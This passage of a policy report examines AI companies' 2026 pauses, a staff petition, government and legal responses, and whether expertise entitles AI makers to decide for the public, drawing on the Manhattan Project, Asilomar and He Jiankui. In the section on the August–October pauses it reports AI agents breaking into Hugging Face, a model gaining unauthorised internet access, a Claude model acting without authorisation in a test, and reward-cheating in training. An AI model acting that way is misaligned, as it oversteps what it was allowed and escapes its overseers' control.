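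A government could change these payoffs by fining companies for racing. If the fine is F and inspectors catch a racing company with probability q, racing costs an average of qF. Alpha then prefers to slow down if 4 − qF is less than 3 when Beta slows, or if 1 − qF is less than 0 when Beta races. Both conditions require qF to be greater than 1, so if inspectors catch half the offenders, any fine above 2 is enough. This makes some sense of the signers' phrase "technical and governance tools". Technical tools, such as ways of checking whether a company has really slowed its training, would raise q, and governance would impose the fine F.

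But the conclusion depends on the payoffs, and AI leaders' own warnings suggest different ones. If Alpha thinks that racing might destroy everyone, including Alpha, then winning the race is worth less. If the payoff for racing against a slow rival drops from 4 to 2 and the others stay the same, Alpha gets more from slowing alongside Beta, which is still worth 3, and would gladly do so if it trusted Beta to slow too. If r is the probability that Beta slows, Alpha expects 3r from slowing and 2r + (1 − r) from racing, so slowing is better when r is greater than one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and in it the companies need confidence in each other more than they need fines.

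This version gives the best defence of a non-binding petition. When rivals' chief scientists sign the same text, each company has more reason to think the others would slow down, which raises r. Schulman wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination".

The game the companies are in probably depends on how each one sees itself. A company that fears any racing at all has the payoffs of the assurance game. A company that thinks it would race safely but its rival would not is in the prisoner's dilemma, because it sees winning as good for the world as well as for its shareholders. Amodei's argument that Anthropic does more good from the front is close to this second view.

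Both examples include only two companies. In reality there are more, and the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. The examples also cover only the companies' payoffs. Two firms could both be satisfied with racing, or with slowing down, and either outcome could leave people outside the game worse off.

### The pauses of August to October

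Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic signed a petition that described the pressure on their companies not to slow down alone. Within weeks, each company had slowed down on its own, at least briefly.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the work the company had paused. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted research use of its most capable models wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then let projects resume case by case. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and can teach it to cheat for the reward. Smaller training runs continued, but on 18 August the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving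 Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as what it monitored, but this did not hold the company back for long. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because so many people were using the model.

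The other pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. At the time, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 28 September it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Neither pause affected the models customers were already using.

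*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents that included a Claude model taking unauthorized actions in a British government test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the petition for both companies' pauses. That is doubtful in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI attributes its pause to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities, and by 30 July Altman had already spoken of pausing training.

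A company can stop some of its training for two weeks and lose little, so the claim that a company cannot slow down alone is too strong. But the companies stopped mainly because their own systems had escaped, and fixing that was in their interest whatever their rivals did. The petition is about a harder case, in which a company with secure laboratories slows down anyway so that everyone else can catch up. None of these pauses tested whether a company would do that.

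The companies also decided for themselves when to pause, what to pause and when the safeguards were good enough to resume. Nobody outside the companies could measure the game's variable q. Steven Adler, who co-founded Guidelight after leaving OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Washington's answer

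The government could already stop a product. In the two months before the petition, Nolan reports, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of another. The signers wanted a way to affect how fast companies developed models, which the government did not yet have, and they wanted other countries to take part.

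President Donald Trump showed little interest in a slowdown. On 13 September, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for one, reporters asked him about it at his golf resort in Ireland. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were raising things "that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His adviser David Sacks told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic", and he held AI developers responsible for the safety of their technology (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Congress was in no hurry either, though Representative Ted Lieu had linked the petition to his proposed bill for an AI kill switch.

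Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the most direct reply. On 20 September he said on television that companies which believed their technology was unsafe could simply stop without anyone forcing them, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story. He also thought the government had enough tools and could have productive talks with China about avoiding shared risks.

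Kratsios had a point about the executives, and the pauses partly support it. But he did not answer the signers' argument that companies would not stop alone because their rivals would gain. Trump and Sacks addressed whether to slow down now, a question the signers had not raised. Even a government that thought the danger remote could have paid for research into how to verify a slowdown.

By late September, the administration and its allies were nearly alone in wanting AI development to accelerate without ground rules, according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), which contrasted Trump even with China's leader, Xi Jinping. The voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House on 29 September made a little progress, but it again consisted of promises by the companies. Truman's officers had kept Szilard's petition in a file. The 2026 petition did better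 only in that it was delivered, and Trump's officials mostly dismissed it.

### The antitrust suit

Suppose the signers had done what the biologists did, and promised one another to stop. They might have broken the law. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California, hoping to represent all such subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, describes their case for the Associated Press. (SpaceXAI is Musk's company.)

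Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. The subscribers argue that the leaders made such an agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly agreed with him. If all four companies improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money. In their complaint, the subscribers also describe *Pacing the Frontier* as an early stage of the same coordination, because senior staff from rival companies signed it together.

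That use of the petition is odd, since the petition asks for regulation and the subscribers accept such requests. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to the companies approaching Congress, the White House or any agency. They also don't mind a company slowing down by itself. They object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even said that AI "could kill us all" if companies were left to settle safety in private agreements.

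Whether several executives praising one essay amounts to an agreement is a question for the court, and the subscribers may lose. But a company's lawyers have to take the possibility seriously, and Amodei had anticipated the problem in the essay, where he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to permit them. So the signers had a respectable reason to petition the state, which Sinofsky's complaint overlooks. A company would lose ground by stopping alone and be sued for agreeing with the others to stop. A government could let the companies act together without either result.

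Berg and his colleagues did not face this problem. They were mostly academics, with no subscribers who could complain of getting less for their money, and in 1974 nobody yet sold anything made with recombinant DNA. Lawyers did frighten the biologists at Asilomar, but by warning that they could be held liable for an accident. AI companies could be sued for negligence and also for agreeing with one another to take precautions. OpenAI has nevertheless said that it will build voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support", which suggests that it does not expect the law to forbid all such cooperation.

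The suit also reflects a fair worry that competitors who agree to slow down for safety could use the same agreement to spend less on research or keep prices high. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they were doing so. The biologists' moratorium was easier to trust in this respect, although Stanford's patent application shows that they too soon had a commercial interest in their work.

### Resigning instead of signing

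An employee who thinks the work is wrong can also leave. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after concluding that Germany would not build a bomb. He later wrote that security officers had a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and that he could show much of it was false. He agreed to keep his reasons for leaving from his colleagues and tell them that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. The laboratory continued its work without him. He did not give a full account until 1985, after decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

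Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X, accusing the industry of unsafe practices and of underestimating what AI could do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He had also worked at OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, quotes him as saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly backed Coxon and added that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

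Two days later Trump dismissed fears of extinction. By the end of the week Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, and Amodei had published his essay. Coxon's warning most likely added to existing pressure. Amodei said the Hugging Face attack had convinced him, and OpenAI had been pausing and disclosing things since July.

A resignation is a commitment because the person actually stops working, and it is harder to fake than a signature. Coxon gave up shares in a company that was preparing to go public, so whatever one thinks of his judgement, he was probably not speaking out for the money. Anthropic employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* risked little, because they were agreeing with their boss.

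How much a departure helps anyone else depends mostly on whether the person leaving can explain it. Rotblat made a greater break with his colleagues than Coxon did, since he left during a war and nobody followed him, but his departure in 1944 warned no one because he had promised not to give his reasons. More people on the project learned of colleagues' objections from Szilard's petition, even though it sat in a file. Coxon could tell everyone at once, a difference due much more to secrecy than to courage.

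Employees who leave, unlike those who only sign, can no longer see what the company is doing or argue against it from inside. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and could still work on reducing it. That is a reason to stay only if staying changes something. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos also meant to have a say in how the bomb was used, but the decision was made without them.

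## Whether expertise justifies deciding for others

When Rotblat and Coxon resigned, they decided only for themselves. The colleagues who stayed kept making decisions that affected everyone, and they needed a better justification than having the power to do so. One possible justification is that they knew more than anyone else. The strongest form of this argument has four premises.

1. The people who make a dangerous technology understand the danger best.
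2. The decision about what to do cannot wait.
3. No body with a legitimate claim to decide is able and willing to do so in time.
4. In such a situation, those who know and can act may decide for everyone until a legitimate body can.

On this argument, the makers may decide now, but only temporarily, and someone else ought to have the job. Amodei could accept this and still say that no one elected him.

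The argument sometimes works. A chemist who finds cyanide in a shared well late at night and caps it satisfies all four premises. Fermi and Szilard came close to satisfying them in 1940, when they kept their measurement of carbon from German physicists before any government had told them to. Few people would now say that they needed permission to withhold it, although theirs was an easy case because the results were their own.

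Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. That is true, but anyone who argues that expertise justifies deciding for others has already admitted it. The premises of that argument therefore have to be good enough to make up for the missing consent.

### Knowing best

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know better are therefore entitled to decide for others. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which these are. His reply to such a person is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even in medicine, he points out, a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A surgeon who notices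 that a stranger on a bus needs an operation may tell him so, but may not operate without his consent.

A defender of the AI companies could answer that Estlund is writing about rulers. He defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command, and Amodei commands nobody outside his company. But the surgeon on the bus would not be giving orders either, and exposing people to danger seems to need at least as good a justification as telling them what to do.

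Estlund thinks some power is legitimate. When the economist Bryan Caplan objected that a majority bosses people just as a panel of experts would, Estlund agreed. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he explained that some bosses have a good answer to his question, but that "because I know best" is not one, whether it comes from economists, the Pope or his own mother. In another contribution to the same Cato Unbound debate (2006), he proposed that expertise can justify political authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken about other things, could accept the claim to expertise.

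He uses juries to show what an acceptable claim might look like. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to find the truth and partly because people who disagree about the defendant can still accept the procedure. The Cambridge review board had some of this authority, but a company's private judgement that its model is safe enough has none, however good the judgement is.

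The weak point in Estlund's view is the word "reasonable". An executive could dismiss everyone who doubts him as unreasonable, and Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, notes that critics doubt whether anyone can draw a principled line between reasonable and unreasonable doubters. Viehoff rejects rule by experts without drawing that line. He starts from the best case he can find for obeying an expert, that it helps you do what you already have reason to do. For example, a walker lost in fog reaches the village more reliably by following a guide than by guessing.

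Following a guide helps a walker only if picking the right guide is easier than finding the path. Viehoff thinks it usually isn't easier for citizens who disagree about politics, because they also disagree about whom to trust. His argument is about the duty to obey, but it applies well to claims about AI. Someone with no training who wonders whether AI might kill everyone can listen to Hubinger, who put the chance above 10 per cent, or to LeCun, who thought Anthropic's alarm was a bid for favourable rules. Both men know how to build AI systems, so choosing between them is nearly as hard as estimating the danger oneself.

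Even if experts agreed completely about a technology's risks and benefits, that wouldn't settle whether to go ahead with it. Suppose they all say that a new kind of AI has one chance in a thousand of killing everyone within ten years, and an even chance of curing most cancers in that time. A woman with an incurable tumour may want the company developing it to go ahead, while her healthy granddaughter wants it to wait. They accept the same figures but disagree about whether the possible cures justify the risk, and nobody at the company has more expertise on that question than they do.

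The people who build a technology may also judge its value differently from others. Estlund warned Caplan that educated people, as a group, might share traits that lead them to miss moral considerations, including traits nobody has yet thought to check for. People who choose to spend their careers on AI presumably like it more than most people do.

The makers' expertise is therefore narrower than the argument requires. They do understand the technology best, but they may know little about its effects outside the laboratory. Oppenheimer, for example, admitted that the Panel knew little about the war in Japan. The makers also have no special knowledge of how much risk other people should accept.

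### No time to ask

An expert who says that a decision cannot wait often means that waiting would do harm. In the summer of 1945, American planners did not intend to invade Japan until November. Truman therefore had some weeks to try a demonstration or offer clearer terms before any soldier died in an invasion. Delay would still have done harm, because people were dying every day in the Pacific and in occupied Asia. Officials could have weighed that harm in making their decision, but it does not show that they had no time to consult anybody.

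AI companies together create some of the urgency that each cites as an excuse, though each can truthfully say that its rivals will not wait. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

An emergency can be real even when the people responding to it caused it. Someone who sets a pan of oil on fire should smother it at once without asking the rest of the household, but the fire is not a reason to keep frying. Similarly, OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to halt its research when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the emergency did not justify training the next model.

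AI companies reply that if a rival is also creating danger, a stronger model may help to reduce it, for instance by finding security flaws before attackers do. Some work on AI is defensive, and this argument may justify it. But to justify its whole programme, a company would have to show that the programme removes more danger than it creates.

### Nobody else to decide

Several of the bodies that eventually took charge did not exist until somebody asked for them. The government set up the NIH advisory committee three months after Berg's letter asked for it, and Cambridge had its citizens' board about two months after the first hearing. Congress took longer to put atomic energy under civilian control. According to the Veterans Breakfast Club, a veterans' group that publishes histories, a civilian commission took over production from the Army in January 1947, seventeen months after Hiroshima.

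Nobody could have created public institutions to deal with the danger while the people who would serve in them knew nothing about it. Experts who keep a danger secret and then say that no public institution is ready to deal with it have partly caused that lack of readiness. Szilard could not avoid this, because the Army had imposed the secrecy. A private company has more choice about what it tells legislators.

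AI leaders can fairly answer that they did ask, and that Congress had passed no law by December 2026. But a company cannot say that there was nobody to ask, because Trump and his advisers heard the case for a slowdown and rejected it, perhaps wrongly.

The law may let the companies treat this as permission to go ahead, but they could still wrong people by doing so. A factory may lawfully release a chemical that no regulator has banned yet. If the owner knows it is poisonous, he still wrongs the people downstream, even if the mayor told him not to worry.

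Governments are also becoming less passive. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the US and China increasing their oversight of AI, and the US Department of War confronting Anthropic early in 2026 over military uses of the company's technology. A government that can do that is able to make decisions about AI, but it is less certain that it wants to make decisions about safety.

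Some people would say that politicians know too little about AI for their decisions to count. According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan similarly thinks uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote, and he denies that this commits the expert/boss fallacy. His argument is roughly that ignorance can disqualify a person from power even if knowledge entitles nobody to it. This is a clever answer to Estlund, but it would not help a company much, because even if Congress is too ignorant to decide about AI, that does not qualify Anthropic to do so.

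The premise also seems to overlook alternatives to the makers other than a legislature. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, criticizes the assumption that science must either govern itself freely or be controlled from above. Funders, universities, professional bodies and journals all influence what scientists do, and she defends self-governance as one part of this larger system. If she is right, experts can nearly always find someone outside their own group who could check a decision, even if no parliament will consider it. Her point fits biologists on public grants better than it fits an AI company, which can pay for its own research and need not submit it to a journal.

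### Deciding for the time being

The last premise is more defensible than Estlund's question suggests, and he supplies some of the support himself. If a robber makes you agree to lend him your car, your consent does not count. Estlund asks whether a refusal might sometimes fail to count too, and he bases one justification of authority, which he calls normative consent, on the idea that it can.

Suppose a doctor comes upon a road accident and tells a bystander to press a cloth against a wound. If he refuses because he never agreed to take her orders, his refusal carries little weight, because he ought to have agreed. She may direct him for the next ten minutes, even though neither he nor any law gave her that power.

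A doctor's authority to direct a bystander in helping a bleeding man depends on the circumstances. Anyone can see that the man is bleeding, the bystander gives up little by helping, and the doctor gains nothing by taking charge. Her authority also clearly ends when the ambulance arrives. An AI company that claims similar authority has to explain why reasonable people can look at the same situation and disagree about who is in danger, and why its investors should profit from its help.

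Anyone who defends self-authorization also has to specify when it ends. The argument allows the makers to decide until a legitimate body can, but the makers themselves judge whether one can. They could go on finding Congress too slow or too badly informed for as long as they liked. The Roman republic dealt with this problem by having a consul appoint a dictator in an emergency, usually for no more than six months, so the dictator did not choose himself and everyone knew roughly when he would leave. Sulla and later Julius Caesar held the office without any such limit, and the republic did not survive for long.

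Temporary power can also become permanent without anyone seizing it, because other people build on the decisions made under it. The NIH's first committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules, and parts of it were still in the guidelines sixteen years later. This probably did little harm, but a company's decision about AI would be harder to reverse once hospitals, schools and armies had reorganized their work around the product.

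Some decisions are permanent. A company that lets anyone download a model, for example, cannot get the copies back. A person who claims only provisional authority should not use it to make a permanent decision, unless the effects of waiting would be just as permanent.

The makers of a technology also have a stake in what is decided about it. Stanford had a patent application pending during the Asilomar conference, and AI companies have shareholders. But people without a stake in a technology usually know less about it. Courts have the same problem with expert witnesses, many of whom favor one side. They let these experts testify, subject to cross-examination, and leave the verdict to a judge or jury.

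### He Jiankui's edited embryos

In December 2015 scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit on editing human genes. Baltimore, who had excluded that subject from Asilomar forty years before, chaired the organizing committee, and Berg was a member. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the committee considered germline editing, which changes the genes that children inherit and pass on. It concluded that using germline editing on patients would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" about the particular use.

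Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. *First gene-edited babies claimed in China* (Marchione, 2018) reports that he worked with couples in which the father had HIV, and tried to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. He told Marchione that "Society will decide what to do next", but he disclaimed that authority after the girls were born.

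A month later he explained himself to the scholar Benjamin Hurlbut. In slides from a talk, Hurlbut (2019) quotes him as saying that a consensus was never going to happen. He thought that once a scientist had produced a safe and healthy child, new ethical and legal rules would come faster. "So, I break the glass," he said. Hurlbut also quotes Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who had said the year before that science was advancing faster than society could grasp its implications. McNutt was not recommending that anyone act alone, but people who believe that society always lags behind science may find it natural to stop waiting for society to agree.

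He Jiankui's reasoning included nearly all of the argument for self-authorization, and each premise was false in his case. He had trained as a physicist and had never run a clinical trial. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that neither girl had the exact genetic change he wanted and that both had unintended ones. There was also no urgency, because medicines had suppressed the fathers' infections and his team washed their sperm, which is enough to prevent transmission.

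A Chinese guideline of 2003 also ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo, although it was not legally binding. Investigators found that He Jiankui had forged his ethics review papers, which suggests he knew that someone could refuse him permission. He also owned shares in genetics companies and, as Chen and colleagues report, concealed this from the couples he recruited. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan.

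He Jiankui defended the parents' right to choose, telling Marchione that they were "as much authorities" on right and wrong as ethicists because their lives were on the line. But his consent forms described the project as AIDS vaccine development, and the children's lives were the ones most obviously at risk.

He Jiankui's critics were not blameless either. Many scientists had known what he intended, and none managed to stop him, even though they were not bound by a secrecy law as Franck's group had been. The Inquirer's *Worries, questions grow on claim of gene-edited babies* reports that the leader of the 2018 summit called the experiment evidence that the scientific community had failed to regulate itself.

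The demand for consensus was also hard to apply. Françoise Baylis, a philosopher who served on the 2015 committee and supports the condition, asks in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing* what consensus people thought He Jiankui had violated. The committee had not explained who would measure agreement or how much was enough. If nobody can show that a condition has been met, people who respect it can never go ahead, while others can use it as an excuse.

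Baltimore also chaired the second summit's committee. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), issued two days after the news broke, condemned the experiment as irresponsible but also said it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Its criteria included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and "attention to societal effects", but not broad societal consensus. The committee may not have meant the list to be complete, and it did call for a forum to encourage public dialogue. Still, a group of experts seems to have relaxed the requirement for societal consensus without consulting the public.

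### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses only one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can yet make, would use the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones, unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe. They thought the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to deal with mirror bacteria, because immune defenses work by recognizing and cutting up ordinary molecules. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack them either, so the bacteria could spread widely. The group included immunologists,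 ecologists and plant disease specialists, as well as some biologists who had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. One of these, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up that aim.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside their warning, so that other scientists could look for mistakes in their reasoning. They expected mirror bacteria to be at least a decade away, and asked for a wide discussion among researchers, governments, funders and the public. They recommended that nobody permit or pay for research aimed at creating the bacteria, but did not want to restrict work on single mirror molecules, which may make useful medicines.

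The 38 scientists did not need the argument for self-authorization. They used their knowledge to warn people and explain their reasons, and they spoke early enough for others to decide. But they did act for everybody in one respect, since a malicious reader could learn from their warning that mirror bacteria might make a terrible weapon. The scientists, rather than a public body, had to weigh that danger against the value of open criticism.

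He Jiankui also believed that institutions were slow, but he tried to hurry them by presenting them with two living, gene-edited children. The mirror life group tried to get institutions to start sooner. This was much easier for the group than it would be for an AI company, because no one was selling mirror bacteria, no rival was about to finish making them, and most of the signers could drop the idea without losing their jobs.

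### How far the precedents carry over to AI

People now routinely compare AI to the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that the US Secretary of Energy called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and that people who want to regulate AI look to nuclear treaties and inspectors for ideas. She thinks these analogies are misdirecting policy, and wants the US government to have time to address the variety of threats from AI.

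One of Gibbons's examples is the American president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Individual heads of AI companies might also make decisions that eventually harm millions, and she finds the analogy helpful as a warning against giving individuals so much responsibility. But a missile does its damage directly, while a released model may do harm later, when some of its users misuse it. Nuclear weapons also offer no parallel to releasing something that anyone can use and improve. The comparison makes the executives seem slightly more accountable than they are, because voters choose the president and members of Congress have proposed laws to limit the president's power to launch first.

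The historical cases differ from AI in other ways that affect the argument.

| | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The US government, in wartime | Mostly public grants | Investors and customers |
| Who could stop the work | The President and the Army | Each laboratory, or its funders | Each company, and governments to some extent |
| What outsiders knew | Almost nothing | The methods and the suspected dangers | The products and public warnings, but only some of the research |
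| Who was using it | Nobody | A small number of laboratories | More than a billion people |

Money is the most important difference between AI and the Manhattan Project. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, argues that the two differ in their political economy, by which he means AI's trillionaires, junk bonds and elaborate finance. He passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. Stopping AI now might, and if so, anyone with a pension fund and any government that wants to be re-elected share the makers' stake in continuing. That makes it harder to find the disinterested body to which the makers are supposed to hand power under the argument for self-authorization.

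The US government also has less direct control over AI than it had over the Manhattan Project. An article in the South China Morning Post about the Genesis Mission, a federal plan to combine government laboratories with the resources of technology companies, describes America as having gone from owner to tenant. Truman could have ended the Manhattan Project with an order, but a government that rents its AI has to negotiate with the companies that own it or pass a law.

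Because the Manhattan Project was secret, Szilard could say that the public had had no chance to form an opinion about the bomb. AI companies also keep many results to themselves, but they cannot say the same about AI, which the public already uses. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

Those users have not consented to the risks of more powerful AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has agreed to use a service, but not to let the company build a system many times more capable. Closing her account would not reduce the danger to her, and people who have never used AI are exposed to it too. Still, a billion users have some experience of what they are being asked to judge, which no citizen had in 1945.

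Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, is more impressed by the similarities between the bomb and AI. He went through Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to find out why people build things they believe could destroy civilization. Some of the physicists thought the discovery was inevitable, and some thought the enemy would make it first. Governments wanted the bomb as a mark of national power. Some people understood the danger but could not quite believe in it. The chemist Frederick Soddy, for example, said in 1904 that whoever controlled atomic energy could destroy the earth, but he did not think it likely. Tallarita admits to a similar failing, since he takes the risk from superintelligence seriously but it has not changed how he lives.

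These similarities are real, and the last one counts against relying on the makers' understanding, because people who know about a danger may not act accordingly. But Tallarita also infers that superintelligence will very probably be built if it is feasible, and one bomb project is weak evidence for that. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility.

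Tallarita's quotation from the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls is more useful than his conclusion. In 1940 they told the British government that an atomic bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They recommended making one anyway, because they thought the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of another. That was a reason to have a bomb to deter Germany, but not to drop one on Japan, which had none. AI companies that say they must keep up with authoritarian states should likewise say which of their decisions this argument justifies. It might justify building a defensive system but not selling a riskier one to the public.

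People discuss the Manhattan Project and Asilomar because they are famous, and they are famous partly because they make good stories. Tooze suspects that such analogies console us because we know the world survived the arms race. Sundaram notes that people have called for an "Asilomar moment" in nanotechnology and climate engineering, and that AI researchers met at the same conference centre in 2017 and drew up 23 principles. A different precedent would lead people to ask different questions. Coral, in *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, prefers the public effort to map human DNA, which draws attention to sharing the benefits.

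This report covers three well-known episodes and adds He Jiankui and mirror life because they are such clear examples. Cases chosen this way cannot show how often experts decide well for other people. Nobody has counted the engineers who quietly dropped a dangerous design, or the laboratories that put their neighbours at risk without causing harm.
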